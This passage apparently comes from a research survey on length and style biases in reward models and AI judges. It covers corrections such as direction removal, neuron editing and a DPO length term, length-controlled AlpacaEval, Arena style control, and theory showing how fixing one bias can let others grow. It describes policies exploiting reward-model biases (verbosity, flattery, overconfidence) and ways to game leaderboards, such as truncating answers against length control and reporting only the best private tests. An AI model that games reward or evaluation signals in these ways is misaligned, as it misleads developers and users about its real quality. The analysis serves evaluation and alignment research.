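The gap shrank in every model, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. Accuracy on the concise solutions hardly changed in the four newer models. After the correction, DeBERTa was right less than half the time on both kinds of solution, so removing its length bias did not make it useful for judging mathematics.

Fein and colleagues tested whether the correction damaged other judgements by applying it on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They call this non-inferior because the loss was reliably smaller than 5 points, but 5 points is also about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Most of the loss came from DeBERTa, which fell by 2.2 points, and AllenAI-Llama-8B, which fell by 1.9.

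Correcting along the mathematics direction reduced the pooled correlation between reward and length in RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues regard the increase as expected, because the correction undoes a penalty on verbosity. That explanation is reasonable for mathematics, but the increase does not show that the model also undervalued long answers to other kinds of prompt.

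### Direction removal in best-of-N

For open-ended instructions, Fein and colleagues built new directions by sampling 64 responses to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts and contrasting the two longest with the two shortest. This requires no labels, but the long and short responses may not be equally good, so the directions may reflect some real quality as well as length.

They then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses to 512 other prompts. The correction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge compared the responses chosen with and without the correction, and the corrected choices had a length-controlled win rate of 54.4% for DeBERTa and between 51.5% and 51.8% for the three Skywork models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B it was only 46.2%, significantly worse than no correction. That model's within-prompt correlation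 was already close to zero (−0.06) before the correction, so there was little length bias to remove, and the correction may have removed some useful information.

In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, average accuracy across the five models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points, and their within-prompt correlations had been very small, between −0.02 and +0.03. Direction removal helps a reward model with a strong length bias, but the benefit for newer models is small.

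Fein and colleagues also tested whether a single direction contains the information about length. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish verbose from concise solutions using the reward model's internal states, removed the direction it had used, and trained a second classifier. In the four newer models, the first classifier was almost perfect. In three of them, the second classifier's probability of ranking a random verbose solution above a random concise one was only 0.51 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. In the smallest, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it was still 0.77, so removing one direction leaves some length information for the final layer to use.

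The same procedure corrected a bias against hedging. Starting a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 23 points on average, and removing the hedging direction brought that drop close to zero. The procedure did not work for sycophancy, where agreement with the user shares a direction with useful information.

### Editing neurons for five features at once

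Shinoda and colleagues intervene throughout the network instead of only at its last internal state. They target five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. They computed the rank correlation between each feature and each neuron's activation on 500 examples from RewardBench, then selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations for each feature. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values from the 500 examples. They aim to have the model score the response as if it were typical on all five features.

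An automatic search for the best number of neurons per feature selected 1.7% of all neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. Most of the neurons correlated with these features were in the early layers.

The researchers compared this edit with the length penalty and calibration by using each to label responses for DPO. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate, then the ordinary win rate, in percent.

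| Reward used for labelling | Llama 3, GRM | Llama 3, FsfairX | Gemma 2, GRM | Gemma 2, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 37.5 / 47.5 | 37.8 / 49.7 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 55.3 / 58.6 |
| Length penalty | 44.5 / 40.2 | 44.0 / 46.9 | 61.5 / 50.0 | 61.0 / 54.6 |
| Calibration | 39.8 / 47.6 | 43.1 / 47.1 | 59.9 / 55.6 | 60.6 / 51.3 |
| Neuron edit | 41.9 / 50.1 | 39.5 / 51.2 | 59.2 / 56.6 | 57.8 / 60.5 |

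All three corrections raised the length-controlled win rate. The penalty lowered the ordinary win rate in every column, and calibration lowered it in three. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that both methods penalise long responses too heavily. The judge's bias toward long responses could also explain the lower ordinary win rates, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The neuron edit usually raised both figures, and the researchers present this as avoiding the trade-off. But the edit did little to correct the length preference, so it could not have overcorrected it. FsfairX scored the longer response higher in 63% of pairs both before and after the edit, and the trained policies' average lengths changed by at most 40 characters in any column. Most of the gains are also small for a benchmark of 805 prompts. The largest, 4.4 points for Llama 3 with GRM, came with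 no reduction in length, so it presumably reflects one of the other features or something the researchers did not measure.

Correcting length alone may have the side effect of increasing exclamation marks. On another set of questions, Gemma averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer when trained with GRM's uncorrected scores, 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with calibration, but 0.49 with the neuron edit. The increase did not occur with FsfairX, and these numbers are small.

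### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward score from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the training objective instead:

average reward − α × (average length) − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

The optimal policy has the same form as before, with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens. Solving for the reward gives

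r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt.

As in ordinary DPO, the last term cancels, which leaves the modified loss

−log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] + α(|y₁| − |y₂|) ),

where y₁ is the preferred response. The new term lets length explain part of the annotators' choice, so the policy has to account only for the rest. ODIN's length head plays a similar role in reward-model training.

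The length term changes how much each pair influences training. In the first update, when the policy still matches the reference policy, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the length term and α = 0.01, a pair whose winner is 50 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.38, and one whose winner is 50 tokens shorter gets 0.62.

Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 in the conversations and 38 versus 35 in the summaries. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers stayed much closer to their length before DPO.

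GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred responses in the data. At the same β, the length term made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, although GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. The benefit was larger when policies were compared at equal length. Policies trained with a small β and the length term wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference policy. A large β keeps answers short by restricting every kind of change, while the length term restricts only length, so the policy can still improve in other ways.

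*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the preference data. The paper changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood and reports 10% to 40% shorter outputs with better performance.

### What each correction requires

| Correction | Data | Access to the reward model's internals | New training | Assumed form of the length effect |
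|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | None, but someone must choose α | No | No | Straight line |
| Calibration | A few hundred or more scored responses, without labels | No | No | Smooth curve, the same for every prompt |
| Direction removal | Contrasting long and short responses | Yes, the last internal state | No | One direction in the activations |
| Neuron edit | A few hundred labelled pairs | Yes, neurons in many layers | No | Neurons whose activity rises or falls with the feature |
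| Length term in DPO | The usual preference pairs, and a choice of α | There is no separate reward model | Yes, one policy for each α tried | Straight line |

A developer who has access only to scores can use the penalty or calibration, and calibration adapts better to the reward model's scale. Direction removal suits cases where someone can produce long and short versions of equally good answers, because comparing them isolates verbosity better than fitting a curve to unrelated responses. Changing a penalty or calibration curve takes seconds, but testing its effect on a policy still requires a training run.

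These experiments selected or labelled responses from a fixed model, or used existing preference pairs. None trained a policy by reinforcement learning against the corrected score, with the policy writing new responses as it changed.

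## Length-controlled evaluation of released models

Many of the trials above report a length-controlled win rate, as does *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers devised this measure to rank finished models. A judge that favours length can rank a verbose model above a better one, which misleads anyone who chooses a model by its rank. Developers also use rankings to decide which version of a model to release, and with such a judge this selects for length much as best-of-N does.

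AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind most of those win rates, has 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark did not control for length at first because human annotators had shown biases similar to the judge's. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

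One extra sentence in the prompt was enough to exploit the length bias. Dubois and colleagues found that the baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

### Setting the length term to zero

To estimate a win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning a route by which the choice of model affects the judge's preference, and try to isolate the effect that does not pass through it. They do this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

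P(judge prefers model m to baseline b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

The regression has three terms:

- θ_m − θ_b is the strength of the model relative to the baseline.
- φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) is the effect of length. Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m is a coefficient for that model. The function tanh flattens out, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, because each further increase in length should matter less.
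- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x allows for the prompt. γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly that difficulty affects this comparison.

If the two answers have the same length, Δ is zero and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is therefore the average prediction without that term:

100 × average over prompts of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

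The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and baseline turns a score of 40% into 60%. Dividing a win rate by length would lose both properties. The researchers estimate prompt difficulties once, using all the models, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change existing scores.

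The following example uses invented coefficients. Two models each answer a prompt of average difficulty, for which the prompt term is zero.

| | Verbose model | Brief model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength relative to the baseline | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Length coefficient φ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Length difference, in standard deviations | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Length term | +0.76 | −0.46 |
| Predicted chance of beating the baseline | 59% | 43% |
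| The same with the length term set to zero | 40% | 55% |

The verbose model looks better before the length adjustment but worse after it. Over a whole benchmark, the prompt term also affects the win rate. If it were +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, the verbose model's length-controlled win rate would be the average of 52% and 29%, or about 41%.

The regression estimates φ from how a model's results vary with the length of its own answers. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the regression has few comparisons near equal length, and the accuracy of the adjusted figure depends heavily on whether tanh is the right curve.

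### How far the scores moved

Dubois and colleagues gave several models the same two instructions, to be concise or to be verbose. Each cell gives the percentage win rate before and after length control.

| Model | Concise answers | Ordinary answers | Verbose answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
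| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Before the adjustment, Claude 2.1 scored almost 9 points higher when told to be verbose than the June 2023 GPT-4 did with its ordinary answers, but afterwards the two were level. Across models, the relative standard deviation of a model's three scores fell from 25% to 10%.

Some of the remaining variation may be justified, since Hu and colleagues' human raters rarely preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones. The length adjustment raised the score for the baseline's concise answers from 22.9% to 41.9%, which is probably further from what people would have chosen.

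Dubois and colleagues checked the whole ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation between the two leaderboards from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, it suggests that the AI judge overrated length more than the voters did, because the Arena ranking had no length adjustment at the time. But a rank correlation over models of very different quality is not enough to determine how much of the length effect to remove.

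The adjustment mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The largest losses in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. One version of Mistral, which combined DPO with best-of-16 selection, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's. It fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost 8 places. Dubois and colleagues consider these changes consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. The leaderboard alone doesn't show whether their developers did so deliberately.

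### A new way to cheat

A developer could exploit the length control itself by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The model would then lose almost only when its answers were short, and the regression would attribute those losses to length instead of to the model.

Dubois and colleagues tested this by truncating GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression raised it to 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on the size of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength first and to length only afterwards. The penalty reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate, and had almost no effect on entries that had not been manipulated.

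They also tested two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one on prompts where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the ordinary win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Measure | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise and verbose prompts | Points gained by truncation |
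|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Balancing is easy to exploit because half of the score can depend on a few prompts. If all of a model's answers are truncated except its best few, those few count as much as all the truncated ones together. Normalisation resists truncation better than the regression, but Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because its result is still a win rate and it did better on the other two measures.

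### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human voters may also reward length and presentation. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added both to the ranking of Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS then ran. The site already used the Bradley-Terry model, with models in place of responses, to turn votes into scores. Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

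P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

Here β is a model's strength, and the four z values compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each z starts as a proportional difference, which for length is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

A 20-token difference in length counts as 0.02 on this scale when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The researchers normalise the values so that the coefficients γ are comparable. The regression estimates these coefficients and the models' strengths together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

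| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of the apparent effect of lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer. If a regression omits a feature, the coefficients of other features can therefore include its effect.

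The next table shows how the ranks of some well-known models changed. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, no control → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
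| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, but dropped below most of the leading models after controlling for length and formatting. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from controlling length and eight from controlling formatting, even though length has the larger coefficient, because a model's movement also depends on how much its style differs from its opponents'. LMSYS describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but with both controls its overall rank did not change, and it rose one place on hard prompts.

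Arena's formula uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each. On Arena, a model whose long answers are full of useful detail therefore loses as much credit for length as one that pads its answers. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials that vary length and formatting directly.

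### Arena's current rankings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It publishes only one version of its web development, image and video rankings.

Style control was optional at first and now appears to be the default for text. An older copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face lists the plain rank first, with the style-controlled rank beside it. A preview version of Grok 3 ranked first without style control and third with it. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes on search answers differently. This exception implies that style control was the default elsewhere by then. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, labels the style-controlled text ranking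 of October 2026 as the default view.

According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because it is easy to add features to. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models. It found two further biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression behind four rankings.

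Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models wrote more expressively, so *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone to the style features. Arena warns that a positive tone, like length, may be correlated with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that also controls for style. These adjustments apply only to features that someone has noticed and can measure.

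### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After users raised questions, LMArena issued a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), saying that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, announced that it would add the public version of Maverick, and tightened its policies for developers.

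The statement gives no scores with or without style control, so it does not establish how much of the entry's success came from style. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking code, lists the experimental Maverick at 1,067, between Grok 3's preview version at 1,071 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,061. These scores probably do not control for style, because LMArena covers the style-controlled ranking in a separate example.

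If such tuning gave Meta an advantage, style control would have removed some of what came from longer answers or more lists. Its regression has only four style terms, for length and formatting, so it would have missed any gain that came just from friendlier or more flattering answers.

Developers can also exploit a leaderboard without changing how any model writes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes undisclosed private testing on Arena, with developers reporting scores selectively. Choosing the best-scoring of several private versions is a form of best-of-N, and it partly selects for luck. The experimental Maverick's score has a standard error of about 4 points. If a developer tested ten equally good versions with that much uncertainty and published only the highest score, it would on average be about 6 points too high. Controlling for style would not remove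 this error.

### What equal length leaves out

Dubois and colleagues call comparison at equal length a simplifying assumption. It underrates a model whose extra length is useful. In the invented example, suppose a quarter of the verbose model's length term reflects content that readers value. The model should then have a 45% chance of winning, so the ordinary figure of 59% is 14 points too high and the length-controlled figure of 40% is 5 points too low.

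Length-controlled scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new training method did more than lengthen answers. For someone choosing a model to use, the raw score is more useful because they will receive answers at their actual length, including any useful detail and any padding. Publishing both scores, as Arena does for text, shows readers how much the adjustment matters, though the gap between them also includes the real value of longer answers.

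Length control can leave an AI judge's other biases in place, such as a preference for its own answers. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on part of their evaluation. Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 as the judge and 45.5% with itself as the judge. Self-preference does not explain all of that increase, because Mistral Large also rated GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus 7 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 did. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, so self-preference did not change this small ranking.

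A stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of AI judges did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. Length control leaves most of a judge's preferences unchanged, and Lamparth and colleagues count it among the single-feature corrections, whose success no fixed audit set can certify. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that a response with no useful content could score highly on a length-controlled benchmark.

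## Theory: why correcting one feature leaves the others

An exact correction for length removes the term a·φ from the proxy reward, but the undescribed error e still has its full effect on the optimal policy. If e gives flattering responses 2 undeserved points and β is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies their odds against equally good responses by about 55, with or without the length correction.

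Lamparth and colleagues prove the same for any list of measurable features. If g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … is the closest fit to the score over an audit set, then subtracting g₁φ₁ from the score removes that term from the closest fit. The first coefficient becomes zero and every other coefficient keeps its value, so the correction does nothing about the other features.

### A model with three features

Correlations between features make the outcome harder to predict. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose three numbers describe a response: its length, how confident it sounds, and its quality. Each is in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The rewards are

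proxy reward = a·length + b·confidence + w·quality, and true reward = w·quality.

Length and confidence are both spurious features here. Under the reference policy, length, confidence and quality are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Length has correlation ρ with confidence and σ with quality (σ no longer denotes the logistic function), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

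The reference policy's density at a response y is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y). The optimal policy multiplies this by exp(cᵀy/β), where c = (a, b, w). Completing the square turns the product into a constant times

exp( −½ (y − Σc/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − Σc/β) ).

So the optimal policy is also normal, with the same covariance and with mean Σc/β. Written out, the averages are

- length: (a + ρb + σw)/β
- confidence: (ρa + b)/β
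- quality: (σa + w)/β

Subtracting the length term sets a to zero, which gives

change in average confidence = −ρa/β, and change in true reward = −σaw/β.

Rewarding length also selects for any trait that correlates with length in the reference policy's responses, and the correction removes that effect. If longer responses hedge more, ρ is negative and the reward for length was lowering confidence, so the correction raises it. If longer responses are better, σ is positive and the correction removes the quality gain that came from rewarding length.

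With a = w = β = 1 and b = 0.5, the effect of removing the length term depends on the correlations ρ and σ in the reference policy's responses. When ρ = −0.4 and σ = 0.3, removing it cuts average length from 1.1 to 0.1, but raises confidence from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers true reward from 1.3 to 1.0. When ρ = 0 and σ = −0.3, the same correction to the same reward model raises true reward from 0.7 to 1.0 and leaves confidence at 0.5. Lamparth and colleagues saw a result like the first case when they trained a policy by reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which made it overconfident and less accurate.

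The change in confidence does not depend on b, though the final level, b/β, does. If the reward model gave no reward for confidence, the correction would still raise average confidence from −0.4 to 0, the reference policy's level. At a fixed β, the correction exposes a bias towards confidence that the length bias had partly cancelled, and does not transfer any reward from length to confidence.

A developer who has not thought of confidence would probably estimate the length effect from length alone. In the first case, the estimated slope is a + ρb + σw = 1.1, slightly more than the true coefficient. Subtracting the estimated effect returns average length to exactly the reference policy's level and makes the score uncorrelated with length, so the usual checks would pass. But confidence is now 0.54 and true reward 0.97, both slightly worse than after the exact correction.

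### Weaker optimisation or a worse target

Removing a term also changes how widely the scores vary. In the first case, their standard deviation under the reference policy falls from 1.57 to 1.12. The optimal policy depends on score/β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. The corrected policy therefore stays closer to the reference policy, and weaker optimisation may explain some of the fall in true reward.

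To separate the two effects, Lamparth and colleagues define a version of the correction that rescales the corrected score to its original size, which in the example means multiplying it by 1.4. The following figures come from applying their formulas and are not in the paper.

| Proxy reward | Average length | Average confidence | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.2 |
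| Length term removed | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Length term removed, then rescaled | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.2 |

With σ = 0.3, the correction lowers true reward if the developer keeps β fixed and raises it if the developer keeps the KL divergence fixed. With σ = 0.6, the correction lowers true reward from 1.60 to 1.56 even at equal KL divergence, because length then predicts quality well enough to be worth keeping.

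Rescaling also multiplies every remaining coefficient by 1.4, so the correction strengthens the other errors and confidence rises to 0.70. Developers can cause this unintentionally, because PPO implementations commonly divide rewards by their spread in each batch. But if longer responses tend to lack the other features that the reward model scores highly, removing the length term can widen the spread, and rescaling then weakens the remaining errors.

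### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two optimal policies at the same β, one for the original proxy reward and one for the corrected one. They ask whether true reward rose and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. The three-feature model can produce every combination:

| Outcome | ρ | σ | Average confidence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
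| Success | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 1.0 |
| Contaminated success | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 1.0 |
| Neutral bias substitution | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Harmful bias substitution | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 1.3 → 1.0 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.3 → 1.0 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

In a contaminated success, true reward improves, but the policy also moves along another spurious feature. A developer who looks only at true reward would mistake this for a clean success and might then optimise harder against a reward model that is still biased on that feature.

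Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried information about quality. A smaller correction would raise true reward in the first case but may only reduce the damage in the second. The overcorrection in the table fits the second case, since removing half of the length term leaves true reward at 1.15, below the original 1.3.

One weakness of the definition is that it counts changes in another spurious feature in either direction. Suppose longer responses are more confident, with ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0. Removing the length term lowers average confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, so both biases shrink, yet this counts as neutral substitution under the definition. Similarly, in Lamparth and colleagues' simulated example of harmful substitution, the second spurious feature falls by 0.16, towards the reference policy's average. Anyone who uses these classes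 should therefore report which way each feature moved.

### What a fixed audit set cannot show

Developers usually test a correction on an audit set, for instance by measuring how often the reward model ranks pairs correctly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish the main outcomes in general. Let B be any score computed from four things on the audit set: the original proxy reward, the corrected proxy reward, the true reward and the features. For any β, they construct four reference policies, keeping everything else fixed, such that

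B₁ = B₂ = B₃ = B₄ for every such score B,

where Bₖ is the value of B when the developer starts from the k-th reference policy. The correction nevertheless leads to success with the first policy, contaminated success with the second, substitution with the third and overcorrection with the fourth. Because B may use the true reward of every response in the audit set, better labels would not help.

The proof uses the three-feature model with a = b = w = 1. The audit set, and therefore every score on it, is the same for every reference policy. But the changes in confidence and true reward, −ρa/β and −σaw/β, depend on the reference policy, because ρ and σ are correlations in its responses. Setting ρ and σ as in the table above produces the four outcomes. The proof also cuts off the normal distributions far from their centre to keep scores bounded, which does not affect the signs of the changes.

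The theorem shows that such reference policies exist, but not how often the policies developers use differ enough to change the outcome. Good audit results may still be some evidence in a correction's favour. The theorem also depends on the audit set being unrelated to the reference policy. If the developer audits responses sampled from the reference policy, the sample contains ρ and σ. Weighting each response by exp(score/β), separately for each prompt, then gives an estimate of what the optimal policy would do. Under strong optimisation that estimate rests on very few responses, so the developer has to sample from the optimised policy instead.

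Even with a single reference policy, ranking accuracy and win rates depend only on which response scores higher, so multiplying every score by 1.4 does not change them. In the earlier example, that multiplication raised true reward from 1.0 to 1.4 and confidence from 0.5 to 0.7. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the overall size of the scores before and after a correction.

The choice of audit set can even determine whether the correction helps. In a second model, Lamparth and colleagues add the square of length to the proxy reward, so that the best-fitting slope on length depends on how long the audited responses are. They set a, b and w to 1, β to 4, ρ to 0.3 and σ to 0.2, and change only the average length in the audit set:

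| Average length in the audit set | Estimated length coefficient | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference policy's | 1.0 | −0.10 |
| 1.5 standard deviations shorter | −1.4 | +0.14 |

With the shorter responses, the estimated coefficient is negative, so the correction adds reward for length. This happens to help because longer responses are better in this model. Simulations with reward models fitted to 100,000 comparisons, repeated 50 times, closely matched the predicted changes. The squared term is artificial, but measured length effects in real reward models are also curved.

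### What measuring the optimised policies can certify

The second theorem is positive. Let π be the optimal policy for the original proxy reward and π′ the one for the corrected proxy reward. Suppose the developer can measure, under both policies, the true reward R and every other spurious feature φⱼ. Then

ΔJ = E_π′[R] − E_π[R] and Δⱼ = E_π′[φⱼ] − E_π[φⱼ]

are enough to identify the outcome correctly every time. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes in the first place, so the theorem is mainly useful as a statement of what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues suggest running best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run against the corrected reward, from at least two different reference policies. They would track length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum, along with correctness.

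Both requirements are hard to meet because developers have to use a judge in place of true reward, and the judge may share the reward model's bias. If a judge's score is quality plus confidence, then in the example of harmful substitution the judged score rises from 1.4 to 1.5 while true reward falls from 1.3 to 1.0. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what people want from a response.

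The list of spurious features also has to be complete. In the three-feature model, any further feature that has correlation τ with length changes by −τa/β, whether or not anyone measures it. For example, if flattery has a correlation of −0.4 with length and a/β = 1, it rises by 0.4, and a developer who left it off the list won't notice. A perfect measure of true reward would still reveal any immediate harm, but the developer could wrongly conclude that a successful correction had not increased any other spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the test can certify "no substitution within the measured panel".

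Adding features to the list makes a false alarm more likely. Measured averages are never exactly equal, so the test should count a change only when it exceeds sampling error. If each of ten unrelated features has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms to miss fewer real shifts.

Even with a complete list of features, the test can miss two kinds of shift. It compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became much more confident on half its prompts and much less confident on the rest. It also excludes features that directly affect true reward. If length has some direct effect on true reward, correcting for sycophancy could make responses too long, and the test would not count this as substitution.

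### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this problem in image recognition, where a classifier can rely on cues that happen to accompany the right answer. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two such cues. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95%.

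They tested four training methods that use labels for a cue to reduce a classifier's reliance on it. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues point to the wrong answer. Each range covers the four methods, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Cues labelled in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15 | 11 | 69 |
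| Background only | −2 to 10 | 14 to 36 | 25 to 59 |
| Object only | 19 to 60 | −3 to 9 | 36 to 65 |
| Both | 2 to 11 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 45 |

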